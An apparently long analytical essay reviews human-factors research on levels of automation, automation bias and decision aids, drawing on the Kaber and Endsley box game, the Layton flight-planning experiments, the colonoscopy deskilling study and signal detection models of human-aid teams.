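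The other half of the finding, that sharing the planning is also worse than leaving it to the computer, rests on the summary of the 1999 paper. In that summary, "automated option generation alone" could cover Rigid System, Supervisory Control and Full Automation. Students have no options to select under Supervisory Control or Full Automation, so a difference between those levels and Decision Support could come from who selects the options as well as who generates them. Only a comparison between Decision Support and Rigid System would isolate the effect of sharing option generation.

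#### Fewer boxes, but fewer missed

By contrast, the students missed fewer boxes as automation increased. The number that reached the centre was highest under Manual Control and lowest under Rigid System, where the computer planned alone, and Automated Decision Making, where person and computer planned together. Kaber and Endsley even credit joint planning with reducing the number of boxes that students overlooked.

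People can deal with fewer boxes and also miss fewer, because boxes could also collide before reaching the centre, so the two counts need not add up to a fixed total. A student planning alone might choose quick, easy boxes and let slow but urgent ones expire, while the computer's plan might put the urgent ones first. Kaber and Endsley do not test this explanation, but if it is right, the loss would come partly from a change of strategy.

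Whether sharing made performance worse overall then depends on how heavily misses are penalised. In an invented example, one student eliminates 100 boxes and misses 25 without the computer's plan, while another eliminates 90 and misses 10 with it. If each miss loses as many points as an elimination earns, the student with the plan scores 80 and the other scores 75. If there is no penalty for misses, their scores are 90 and 100. In air traffic control, a missed conflict matters far more than a slightly lower rate of work, so the number of tasks completed would be the wrong reason to reject an aid.

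#### Worse than what, again

In a talk in 2000, Endsley said the result showed that people are "hindered by automation that assists in strategy generation", and gave decision-support systems as the example. The 1997 paper compares the shared levels with Action Support and Batch Processing, in both of which the computer was already helping to eliminate boxes. It does not report that students under Decision Support dealt with fewer boxes than students under Manual Control, and the Decision Support group did better on misses. Most listeners, however, would take Endsley's summary to mean that people did worse with decision support than without it.

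So the experiment gives designers a reason to hesitate before adding proposed plans to a system that already carries out the operator's own plans. It is much weaker evidence that an operator with a decision-support system would be better off with no automation at all. The two recommendations are easy to confuse because the person does the planning under both Manual Control and Batch Processing.

The claim that people benefit most from automated implementation has a similar problem. Going from Manual Control to Action Support adds computer help with both monitoring and implementing, and no level in the table adds one without the other, so some of the large improvement could come from the monitoring.

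### Why sharing might cost something

Kaber and Endsley suggest that involving operators in option generation may have overloaded them. This explanation is incomplete, because operators do all of the planning under Batch Processing and manage fine. If planning were the burden, sharing it should have made the task easier. The overload must come from work that exists only when there are two planners: reading the computer's plan, comparing it with one's own, and deciding which parts of each to keep.

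Endsley and Selcon had warned about this extra work, and the loss resembles the slowing that Selcon found in 1990 when probabilities were close. But the experiment did not measure how long students spent comparing plans, and at least three other features of the task could have caused or increased the loss.

One possible explanation is that a level with shared planning needs more clicks, because the student has to call up the computer's proposals, enter her own and indicate which one she wants. Aretz and colleagues had already shown that having to request advice can be enough to lower performance. If clicks explain the loss, a better screen would remove it, and we would learn little from the result about how people weigh advice. Rigid System offers a partial check, since the student there also has to read the computer's proposals and pick one. If she did well under Rigid System and badly under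 Decision Support, reading and picking could not be the main cause, though entering her own plan could still be.

The students were also new to the game. A novice has no settled way of choosing boxes, so she may have to evaluate the computer's plan from scratch each time. An experienced controller would probably see at a glance whether the plan was sensible. But an expert also has more information of her own and firmer views, so she could have more disagreements with the computer to resolve.

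Time pressure is probably the most important of the three. In this game, boxes keep moving while the student compares plans. A student who needs 6 seconds per box would deal with 100 in a ten-minute trial. If comparing plans added one second per box, she would deal with about 86. In a self-paced task, the comparison would only make each decision one second longer.

Time pressure and the extra work of combining advice are compatible explanations, since time pressure turns that extra work into a loss of performance, but they lead to different predictions. If the loss comes only from time pressure, it should shrink as the game slows down. Kaber and Endsley describe only one speed setting in the experiment, and varying it would have been an easy way to test this prediction.

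#### Thirty students and ten levels

All this assumes the loss is real, but the experiment was small for the number of levels it compared. Thirty students each did two trials of each kind, which makes 60 per kind, or six per level if the researchers divided them equally. If each student worked at only one level, each level had three students.

With three students per level, a difference between two levels must be about 1.7 times the standard deviation between students to reach significance in an ordinary test, which is a very large effect. Ten levels also allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and a cautious analyst would raise the threshold to account for them. Comparing all four shared levels with the two levels of human planning is more sensitive, because it compares twelve students with six. This lowers the threshold to about one standard deviation, which is still large.

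For this reason, the grouped result on joint generation is more believable than any single comparison between two levels, even the clean one between Batch Processing and Decision Support. The small number of students also weakens the null results. Kaber and Endsley concluded that who selected the option made no difference to performance, because Decision Support, Blended Decision Making and Automated Decision Making did not differ significantly. But a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed.

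### Taking over, and knowing what is going on

Batch Processing did well in normal operation, but it was one of the two worst levels when the automation stopped and students had to take over. Students who had been queuing boxes in advance, under Batch Processing or Automated Decision Making, took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes. Students who had taken part in implementation recovered best. The researchers' explanation is that a queue lets people think about future boxes, so they pay less attention to what is happening now, including whether the computer has stopped.

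A designer who wants high performance in normal operation and quick recovery would therefore consider Action Support. Students performed much better with it than manually, and they still had to act on each box themselves. This advice depends on how serious a failure would be and on how the experimenters produced failures. Their handovers lasted exactly a minute and came three times in ten minutes, so the students presumably learned to expect them, unlike a pilot whose autopilot has worked for years.

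The results on situation awareness are harder to reconcile with the navigation experiment, in which Endsley and Kiris found that automation reduced comprehension. In the game with the boxes, comprehension was better at four of the more automated levels, where the student did not have to select the plan alone: Blended Decision Making, Automated Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation. Students who watched the computer do everything had a better understanding of which boxes mattered than students who did everything by hand. Perception and projection did not differ significantly between levels.

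Kaber and Endsley think that students had time to look at the screen because they no longer had to make the selection. That makes sense for a game with more boxes than anyone can handle. The driver in the navigation task probably wasn't short of attention, so automation freed up little time and mostly removed her reason to think. Passive watching may well harm understanding when a task is quiet, even if it helps when the task is frantic.

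Better understanding did not guarantee a faster recovery. Under Automated Decision Making, students had some of the best comprehension scores and some of the slowest recoveries. Designers who follow Endsley's advice and aim for situation awareness would have rated that level highly on the freeze questions and not expected the slow recoveries when the automation stopped. One possible reason is that students answered the questions while the screen was frozen and they had nothing else to do, whereas at a handover they had to notice in time that they needed to act.

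### Did anyone find the loss again?

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a later paper, sums up the usual hope that performance rises with the degree of automation, and that a medium degree offers most of the benefit while keeping the operator in practice. It adds that the few studies that had tested this systematically had "somewhat mixed results". The same researchers ran two of these tests.

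Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) applied the levels to a simulated telerobot, a robot that an operator controls from a distance. Higher levels improved performance while the automation worked, but operators coped worse after it failed. This agrees with the finding that people should keep some role in implementation if they may have to take over. The experiment does not isolate the effect of joint option generation, because moving to a higher level generally automates several functions at once. An operator might do better under Supervisory Control than under Decision Support because he no longer shares the planning, or because he no longer has to select an option.

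Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, combined levels of automation with adaptive automation, in which control passes back and forth between person and computer. The experiment seems to be the one in Kaber's 1996 dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*. Thirty people again carried out a dynamic control task, this time while also monitoring a gauge. Kaber tested five of the ten levels and varied how much of the time the automation was on, from 0% to 100%.

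| Level tested | Who generates options |
|---|---|
| Batch Processing | person |
| Shared Control | both |
| Blended Decision Making | both |
| Supervisory Control | computer |
| Full Automation | computer |

Batch Processing gave the best overall performance, which is expected if shared planning lowers performance, but this result is not a replication of the original finding. Kaber left out Decision Support and Rigid System, the two levels that differ from Batch Processing only in who plans. The two shared levels that were tested differ from it in other ways too, Shared Control in implementation and Blended Decision Making in selection. Batch Processing also beat Supervisory Control and Full Automation, where the computer planned alone, so its advantage may have come from people being good at planning this task rather than from a problem with sharing. To reproduce the original finding, the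 two shared levels would also have to score below Supervisory Control and Full Automation, and Kaber's summary does not give their order.

Performance was best when the automation was on all the time, but Batch Processing was apparently not the best level in that condition. Continuous automation is the closest match to normal operation in the earlier experiment, so one would expect Batch Processing to lead there. Its overall lead must come from the conditions in which people switched between manual and automated control. Perhaps it makes switching easier, because the person does the planning in both modes and only has to take over the implementation.

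On average, the share of time under automation had little effect on performance compared with the level of automation. The comparison included an unaided baseline, since people did the whole task by hand at a share of 0%. If going from no automation to constant automation changed little on average, either all five levels made only a modest difference or some helped and others hurt. The second possibility would fit the claim that some kinds of help lower performance below the unaided baseline. Kaber's summary does not show which explanation is right, and the natural way to check would be to compare each level with manual work.

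The evidence for a loss from joint generation therefore comes mainly from the original thirty students. The follow-ups are consistent with that loss, but they come from the same small group of researchers, and neither includes the comparison needed to confirm it. The evidence that automation can make recovery harder is stronger, since this effect appeared in the navigation task, in the game and with the telerobot.

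### Losing an aid after months of use

A ten-minute trial can show that people lose track of events, but it is too short to show that they lose a skill, which Kaber and Endsley list as a separate consequence of being out of the loop. The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied nineteen experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the video. It was in use on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after:

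| Period | AI in use | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | no | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the AI arrived | no | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the AI arrived | yes | 734 | 25.3% |

When the endoscopists worked without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They concluded that regular use of AI may have made the endoscopists worse at working without it.

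Even with the AI, endoscopists had an adenoma detection rate of 25.3%, lower than their rate without it a few months earlier. If deskilling were the only change, they would have lost skill so quickly that the AI's help could no longer make up for the loss. That is possible, but something else, such as a different mix of patients, is at least as likely to have lowered detection for everyone in the second period. On days without AI in the same months, the rate was 22.4%, and the difference from 25.3% is small enough to be chance.

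When the study came out, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London proposed a heavier workload as the cause. The number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and busier endoscopists may find less even if they have lost no skill. He also doubted that the nineteen endoscopists could lose skill in three months, because each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop without any loss of skill would still be a problem, and the out-of-the-loop experiments suggest how it could happen. An endoscopist used to a system that marks suspicious spots may search the image less actively, and may not search harder when the system is off. She could presumably correct that habit within a few sessions, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Following the same endoscopists through several weeks without AI would help distinguish the habit from a loss of skill. Researchers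 would also need a group of endoscopists at the same centres who never received the AI, to rule out workload and patients as causes of the drop.

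## Plans suggested by a computer and the errors they introduce

The students in the box game and the endoscopists in Poland had trouble after the computer's help stopped. Operators can also have trouble while the help continues, if they follow a bad plan the computer proposes. Endsley and Selcon claimed that incorrect advice reduces the quality of decisions, but cited no evidence. The best-known evidence comes from airline pilots who had to find a way around thunderstorms.

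### Brittleness, and the person as a safety valve

Engineers call a system brittle if it works in the situations its designers foresaw and fails in others. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, give four causes of brittleness. The designers may not have thought of a situation. They may have knowingly used a simplified model of the task because a better one would have cost too much, taken too long, or required technology that did not exist. They may have misjudged how their system would behave. Or they may have made a mistake building it.

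Designers may know about a simplification without being able to predict every error it will cause. Suppose the designers of a flight-planning program let it treat the weather forecast as certain. They know that forecasts are often wrong, but they cannot list every combination of storms and routes in which that assumption will produce a dangerous plan. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues considered the knowledge in such programs likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task. If so, designers have to plan for brittleness even in a good system.

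The usual remedy is to let a person make the final decision, as a "safety valve". The engineers who promised that the pilot would stay in charge of the electronic crewmember partly relied on this safeguard. A pilot knows that storms can move in unexpected ways, so he should notice when a plan ignores this.

If q is the share of cases in which the system's recommendation is poor, and a is the chance that the operator accepts a poor recommendation, then bad plans get past the operator in q × a of all cases. A designer might estimate a by asking how often experts would choose the bad plan on their own. By this estimate, if experts would choose it 10% of the time and the system's recommendation is poor in 5% of cases, bad plans get through in only 0.5% of cases.

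This estimate assumes that seeing the recommendation does not change the expert's judgement. If seeing it raises a from 10% to 40%, bad plans get through in 2% of cases, four times as often as the designer expected. The 5% is invented, but the 10% and the 40% come from the experiment with the airline pilots.

### Three versions of a flight planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how computer-generated plans change the way people explore and judge alternatives. En-route planning means rerouting an aircraft in flight, for example because of weather, traffic or a medical emergency. Their tool showed the current weather and a one-hour-ahead forecast on a map of the United States. A second screen listed the flying time, arrival time and remaining fuel for up to four routes so a pilot could compare them.

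The researchers made three versions of the tool, which differed in when the computer proposed a route:

| Version | When the computer proposes a route |
|---|---|
| Sketching | never: the pilot draws a route by clicking on navigational points |
| On request | when the pilot sets limits on turbulence and precipitation and asks for the shortest route within them |
| Automatic | as soon as it detects a problem with the original route |

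Pilots with the on-request version could also sketch routes, and pilots with the automatic version could both sketch routes and request them from the computer. In all three versions, the computer calculated the fuel, times and best altitudes for any route on the screen.

The researchers randomly assigned thirty men from eight major airlines to the three versions, ten to each. The men had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. After about an hour and a half of training, they all worked through the same four cases in the same order while saying aloud what they were thinking.

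The experiment has no fully unaided baseline, because even the sketching version did calculations for the pilot. But the pilots who sketched received no recommendation, so they are a fair baseline for the effect of recommendations.

### A gap between two storms

Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer would propose a poor route. The aircraft has just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, and thunderstorms are scattered over a large area ahead. Some reach 43,000 feet, and the aircraft can climb no higher than 33,000.

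With its default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the tool proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. The forecast map showed an open gap there, but summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and the two could have merged while the aircraft was on its way. The tool did not account for this because it calculated routes as if the forecast were certain. It would propose a better route to the west if the pilot accepted light turbulence and light precipitation.

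| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 |

In their conclusion, Layton and colleagues write that a design could "induce 40% of the pilots studied to select a poor flight plan". That figure is too high, because 10% of pilots chose the same route without any suggestion. The automatic version added 30 percentage points, at best estimate.

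Even that is uncertain with ten pilots per group. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these choices. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = .30 for four pilots of ten against one of ten, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −8 to +60 percentage points. Combining the two versions that could propose routes (seven pilots of twenty against one of ten) gives p = .21. From this case alone, we could not rule out that the suggestion had no effect.

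The pilots who sketched also had problems. One flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others each tried six routes before settling on one. A count of pilots who took the poor eastern route leaves out these problems, so it makes planning without recommendations look somewhat better than it was.

### The same pull on a harmless choice

The first case gives much stronger evidence that a suggestion changes what pilots choose. In this case, a line of thunderstorms blocks a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All thirty pilots chose routes north of the storms. The computer's route passed close to the storms to save fuel, and nine of the ten pilots in each of the on-request and automatic groups chose it. Of the ten pilots who sketched, two arrived at the same route and six stayed farther north. The difference between the groups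 is significant (p < .004).

All these routes were reasonable, so the suggestion did no harm here. The pilots' comments show why their choices differed. Those who sketched the more northerly routes talked about what would happen if the storms moved or new ones developed. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Most of the others saw that the computer's route avoided the forecast weather and accepted it. This habit saved fuel in the first case but could lead a pilot into the gap between two storms in the third.

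Layton and colleagues had not expected this result, although they had predicted in general terms that pilots given an automatic suggestion would think less about uncertain forecasts. They had not noticed that the prediction applied to the first case and, by their own account, had made the same oversight as the pilots with the automatic version. They recommend that designers predict what users will do in each scenario separately, and then test those predictions.

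### How a suggestion changes the planning

A suggestion can affect which data the pilot looks at while planning, which alternatives he generates, and how he judges the suggested route against them. The experiment provides some evidence on each of these.

A pilot who sketches has to decide at every navigational point where to go next. In the first case, he reaches a point north of the storms where he can turn towards Chicago or continue east for a while. To choose, he zooms in on that part of the map and sees how close the early turn comes to the forecast storms, which prompts him to ask what happens if the forecast is wrong. A pilot who receives a complete route doesn't have to make these decisions. Eighteen of the twenty pilots in the on-request and automatic groups judged the route on the map of the whole country, where it seemed to clear the storms.

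In the first case, nine or ten pilots in every group opened the radar display, so the difference was not due to these pilots ignoring the weather. What they displayed differed clearly only in the jet routes, the network of airways that a pilot needs to see to change a route in detail. All ten pilots who sketched displayed them, but only five of the ten with the automatic version did.

The effect on whether pilots explore alternatives is less consistent. In the first case, four of the ten pilots who sketched worked out routes on both sides of the storms, and none of the other twenty did. In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out both eastern and western routes, compared with five of those who sketched and three in the on-request group. An automatic suggestion therefore does not always stop people from exploring, though in this case the eastern route may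 have looked risky enough to make pilots search for another.

Several pilots with the automatic version then made a mistake when they compared the two routes. They drew a western route, or changed the limits so that the computer produced one, and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, so they rejected the western route. They saw no other plausible alternative and returned to the eastern route.

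This comparison was biased against the western route. The tool had found the eastern route by searching for one without forecast turbulence, so that route was bound to do well when the pilot checked it against the same forecast. The suggestion's main weakness was that the forecast might be wrong. No display showed this, so a pilot could check the suggestion carefully without discovering it.

People often reject an option because it fails on one criterion, a shortcut the psychologist Amos Tversky called elimination by aspects. They do this without a computer's advice too. The one pilot who sketched the eastern route had chosen it leg by leg, each time picking the next point that seemed farthest from a storm, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. The automatic suggestion gave pilots a bad route to fall back on after they had used the shortcut to reject the good one,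 but it probably did not cause them to use the shortcut.

### Obedience, skipped checks or poor comparison

Automation bias is the usual term for the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves. It covers errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the computer gave no warning. It would be an error of commission to choose the eastern route because the tool suggested it. But the term does not explain how such errors arise, and Layton and colleagues thought that labels such as "overreliance" were too shallow to help a designer.

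At least three explanations are possible, and they predict different behaviour in the third case:

| Explanation | Expected behaviour | What pilots with the automatic version did |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | accept the route without working out another | 9 of 10 worked out routes on both sides |
| Skipped checking | accept the route without looking at the weather | 10 of 10 opened the radar display |
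| Poor comparison | look at the weather and at another route, but judge the suggestion too leniently | several rejected the western route for turbulence alone |

Four of these ten pilots accepted the poor route. All four had looked at the radar, and at least three had worked out an alternative, since only one of the ten failed to do so. Simple obedience and a complete lack of checking therefore cannot explain most of the errors, and telling such pilots to check the computer's advice would not have helped them much.

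Skipped checking better explains the first case, in which many pilots accepted the suggestion after a quick look at the national map. This did no harm because the route was fine. Together, the two cases suggest that people check more when a suggestion looks doubtful, but that more checking doesn't always find the fault.

The data don't show whether pilots compared the routes poorly or deferred to the computer in a subtler way. A pilot may work out an alternative, see drawbacks in both routes, and choose the computer's because he assumes its choice is better informed than his. He would behave just like a pilot who had only overlooked the uncertainty. Asking pilots to think aloud helps a little, but people don't say everything they think. To test for deference, researchers could show every pilot the same eastern route, but tell some that it came from the computer and others that a trainee drew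 it. If both groups chose it equally often, trust in the computer could not be the cause.

Two pilots who chose the eastern route said in the debriefing that they would prefer the western one. One had the automatic version, and the other had sketched the eastern route on his own. They may have known enough to reject it but failed to use that knowledge while planning. But a debriefing gives people a second look at the problem, and being asked about their choice may make them suspect it was wrong.

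### Does it matter that the suggestion comes early?

Smith, McCoy and Layton emphasize timing. In their summary of the research, a recommendation that comes early in a person's own evaluation can change how he assesses the situation and evaluates alternatives. If the recommendation is poor because the system is brittle, it can strongly influence him to make a poor decision.

The results from the thirty pilots are consistent with this claim but barely test it. The automatic version proposed a route before the pilot had done anything, while the on-request version waited until the pilot asked. Four pilots took the poor route with the automatic version and three with the on-request version, and in the first case the two versions had equal numbers. The difference between having suggestions and having none was larger than the difference between early and later suggestions.

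Pilots with the on-request version often asked early, though. One of them only glanced at the weather in the third case before he let the computer find a route. A proper test of timing would make some pilots finish a plan of their own before they saw the computer's. (Critiquing systems, which the same research group also studied, use that order.)

The thirty pilots were also new to the tool. Airline dispatchers also plan routes, working from the ground on many flights a day. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers. The 1997 paper combines the dispatchers with the pilots and reaches the same conclusion about recommendations, so the effect is probably not confined to people who rarely plan a whole route themselves.

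The larger sample makes the conclusion only moderately more credible. If the researchers divided the dispatchers equally, the two experiments together had 19 people per version. If the dispatchers accepted the poor route about as often as the pilots did, roughly 2 of 19 people accepted it with the sketching version and 8 of 19 with the automatic one. Fisher's test would then give p = .06.

### Wrong advice compared with no aid

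The flight-planning experiments compare one aid with another. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, included pilots who had no aid. Twenty-seven pilots each flew twenty simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice is a good test of advice because the right response depends on where the ice forms. A tail stall may require nearly the opposite response to a wing stall, and the pilot has little time to work out which one is happening.

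Nine pilots flew without help. Nine had a status display, which gave them information about the icing, and nine had a command display, which recommended what to do about it. The researchers also varied whether the information was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with the kind of icing, when the ice began to form, and whether the pilot was using the autopilot.

Pilots who received accurate information from either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid, but those who received inaccurate information did worse. Inaccurate information was particularly harmful with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar.

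This directly supports the claim that incorrect advice can lower performance below the unaided baseline. It also narrows the claim, because pilots with the same displays did better than the baseline when the information was accurate.

Wrong commands did more harm, which fits the account of the flight planner. A pilot can follow a command without deciding for himself what to do. If he is told only that there is ice on the wing, he still has to make that decision, and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with ice there. When the icing is familiar, he has more information of his own to help him recognise a mistake.

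Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better than command displays in high-risk work unless one can assume the aid is perfectly reliable. This favours Endsley and Selcon's proposal to support situation awareness instead of recommending actions. But a wrong status display gives the pilot a false picture of the situation, which can make an otherwise good decision disastrous. The comparison used nine pilots per display, so the size of the difference between displays is uncertain even though each pilot flew many approaches.

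An experiment can find such a loss only if it includes an unaided group and analyses right and wrong advice separately. Many experiments lack one or the other. Villavicencio and colleagues, for example, tested uncertainty labels without an unaided group.

### How often would the advice have to be wrong?

One objection is that researchers chose these situations to make the aid fail. Layton and colleagues say they selected the third case because the computer's suggestion was poor. Almost any aid would look bad if tested only on its mistakes, so an airline can't decide whether to install the tool based only on the share of pilots who followed a bad suggestion. It also needs to know how much the tool helps when it is right.

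In the second case, a pilot flying from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, can pass a line of storms to the north or to the south. The southern storm looks smaller, but the southern route has headwinds and the northern route has tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten who sketched had not looked at the winds. The tool took the winds into account and proposed the northern route, and all ten pilots with the automatic version flew north.

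Counting the good choices in both cases gives this comparison:

| | Second case: took the faster northern route | Third case: avoided the poor eastern route | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| On request | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Automatic | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Always following the automatic suggestion | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The automatic suggestion was poor in one of these two cases, yet pilots who received it made about as many good choices as pilots who did not. They also did much better than they would have by always following it. Judged only by the number of good choices, pilots were fairly effective as a safeguard against poor suggestions.

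One can calculate how often the suggestion would have to be poor for its benefits and costs to cancel out. When it was good, it reduced the share of pilots who chose the worse route from 40% to 0%, a gain of 40 percentage points. When it was poor, it raised the share from 10% to 40%, a loss of 30 points. If q is the share of cases with a poor suggestion, and the error in the third case is k times as costly as the error in the second, the average benefit is

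(1 − q) × 40 − q × 30 × k

This is zero when

q = 40 / (40 + 30 × k)

With k = 1, the break-even share is 57%, so an airline could tolerate a tool that was wrong more than half the time. But the two errors are not equally costly. Flying south wastes eight minutes, while flying between two growing thunderstorms can endanger everyone on board. The break-even share falls quickly as k rises:

| Cost of the third-case error relative to the second-case error (k) | Break-even share of poor suggestions |
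|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% |

The value of k depends mainly on how often a flight on such a route ends in an accident, which the experiment did not measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the southern detour in the second case costs the airline $1,000 and an accident costs $500 million. If one in 50,000 flights through such a gap ended in an accident, accidents would cost an average of $10,000 per flight and k would be 10. If one in 5,000 did, k would be 100. The risk may well be low, because most crews would see on their own radar that the storms were closing and turn away, but a small change in the risk changes the break-even share a lot.

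The small samples affect the break-even share less than the value of k does. With k = 100, using the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss, about 60 points instead of 30, lowers the break-even share from 1.3% to 0.7%. Raising k from 100 to 1,000 lowers it to about a tenth of its value.

A few chosen failures are not enough to show that an aid is bad overall, as the objection says, but they may still be important. An aid that brings a small benefit in routine cases and occasionally contributes to a disaster needs to be very reliable to be worth having. Brittleness makes that reliability harder to achieve, because designers are most likely to have overlooked unusual situations, and in aviation those are often the dangerous ones.

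The calculation also treats the chance of accepting a poor suggestion as fixed, but experience could raise or lower it. Every pilot in the automatic group had received two good suggestions before the poor one. In regular service, a pilot might have received hundreds of good ones, and might check the next one less carefully. He might also have seen a few poor ones and learned to check for changes in the forecast, which the tool ignores.

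Airlines now use tools of this kind, but their figures do not yet give a value for q. Aerospace America reports on Flyways, software that alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they plan a route. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions. This rate does not measure how many suggestions were right, since dispatchers may accept a bad suggestion, or reject a good one because the saving is too small or they are too busy to consider it. To estimate q, an airline would have to check both the accepted and the rejected suggestions against the weather that developed.

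## How people weigh the system's answer against their own

The dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted about a third of the software's suggestions, so they must have had some way of choosing between its judgement and their own. Some ways of choosing help people perform better than they would without the system, but others make them perform worse, even when the system is more accurate than they are. Simple probability shows which ways help, and several experiments have measured how people actually choose.

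### When is advice worth considering?

Designers in the 1980s generally assumed that a system that recommends an answer is more useful than one that only supplies information. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a paper that dates from 1989 and went online in 2013, showed how this assumption can fail. Their example has five premises:

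- The aid's recommendation is right 70% of the time.
- The person is right 60% of the time without the aid.
- She considers each recommendation and accepts half of them.
- She accepts wrong recommendations as often as right ones.
- When she rejects one, she has less time left to solve the problem herself and is right only 40% of the time.

Her accuracy is then

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

She does worse than the aid, and worse than she would have done without it.

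She falls below the unaided baseline because considering the advice takes time. If it took no time and her own accuracy stayed at 60%, she would score 65% overall, halfway between her own accuracy and the aid's. If she accepts half the recommendations, the aid harms her only if her accuracy after a rejection falls below 50%. Lehner and colleagues chose the 40% figure as an illustration and give no data for it. A drop of that size is plausible for a pilot with a few seconds to act, but much less so for a radiologist with no deadline.

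Her accuracy also depends on how often she accepts the recommendations, and is 0.4 + 0.3*a* if she accepts a share *a* of them. It exceeds 60% once she accepts more than two thirds, and is highest when she accepts them all. Lehner and colleagues concluded that she would do better to routinely follow the aid, or routinely ignore it, than to consider its advice case by case.

That conclusion holds only if she cannot tell right advice from wrong. Lehner and colleagues defended this premise by arguing that otherwise she, the weaker problem solver, would be outperforming the aid before she had started on the problem. This seems too strong, because she may know something the aid doesn't account for, such as how quickly summer storms can merge.

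But even with an opinion of her own, she does best to side with the aid whenever they disagree, unless she can identify some of the cases in which she is right. The same is true of the person who is 70% accurate and has an aid that is 80% accurate.

Lehner and colleagues calculated how well she would do if she had some ability of this kind:

| What the person can do | Accuracy of the aid | Accuracy with the aid |
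|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones | 70% | 66% |
| Accepts 90% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones | 55% | 68% |
| Predicts with 70% accuracy whether she can solve the problem, and uses the aid only when she expects to fail | 70% | 74% |

With the moderate ability in the top row, she beats her own 60% but not the aid. To beat the aid, she would have to accept about 78% of its right recommendations and reject 78% of its wrong ones. Someone who can predict her own success needs less skill to beat the aid, partly because she wastes no time on advice that she then rejects. These figures don't show how easily people acquire such skills, but Lehner and Zirk found in 1987 that even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked could greatly improve performance.

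An aid is also less useful if it tends to be right on the same problems as the person, as when engineers design an expert system to imitate human experts. Lehner and colleagues considered the extreme case, an aid that solves every problem the person would solve. They calculated that her accuracy would be 67% instead of 68%, and called the effect small. But the 68% should be 66%, as in the table, and the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 66% assumes that she is right 40% of the time after rejecting advice, while the 67% assumes 60%. With 60% in both calculations, her accuracy falls from 74% to 67%, which is not small.

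### The best possible combination

The 1989 analysis treats an answer as either right or wrong. People usually also have some sense of how strongly the evidence supports their answer, which can help them judge when they are likely to be right in a disagreement with the system. Signal detection theory describes how much this sense can help.

Suppose a radiologist has to say whether a shadow on an image is a tumour. Tumours look more suspicious to her on average than harmless shadows, but some harmless shadows look more suspicious than some tumours. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 she is guessing. If tumours and harmless shadows are equally common and she has no bias towards either answer, the share of cases she gets right is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person with a d′ of 1.5 would then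 be right 77% of the time, and an aid with a d′ of 2.0 would be right 84% of the time.

If their errors are independent, the best rule is to multiply each source's evidence by its own d′ and add the results. For this weighted sum, the two averages are d′₁² + d′₂² apart and the standard deviation is √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Dividing one by the other gives

team d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

For 1.5 and 2.0 this is 2.5, or 89% correct.

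A radiologist and an AI that look at the same image are unlikely to make independent errors. If ρ is the correlation between their evidence among cases with the same true answer, the best combination is

team d′² = (d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ at 0.5, team d′ is about 2.08, or 85% correct, only one percentage point better than the aid alone. With ρ at 0.75, team d′ is exactly 2.0, the same as the aid's, so the person adds nothing.

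These are the results of several rules for the same person and aid:

| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 77% |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 81% |
| Aid alone | 84% |
| Best combination, ρ = 0.5 | 85% |
| Equal weight to both, independent errors | 89% |
| Best combination, independent errors | 89% |

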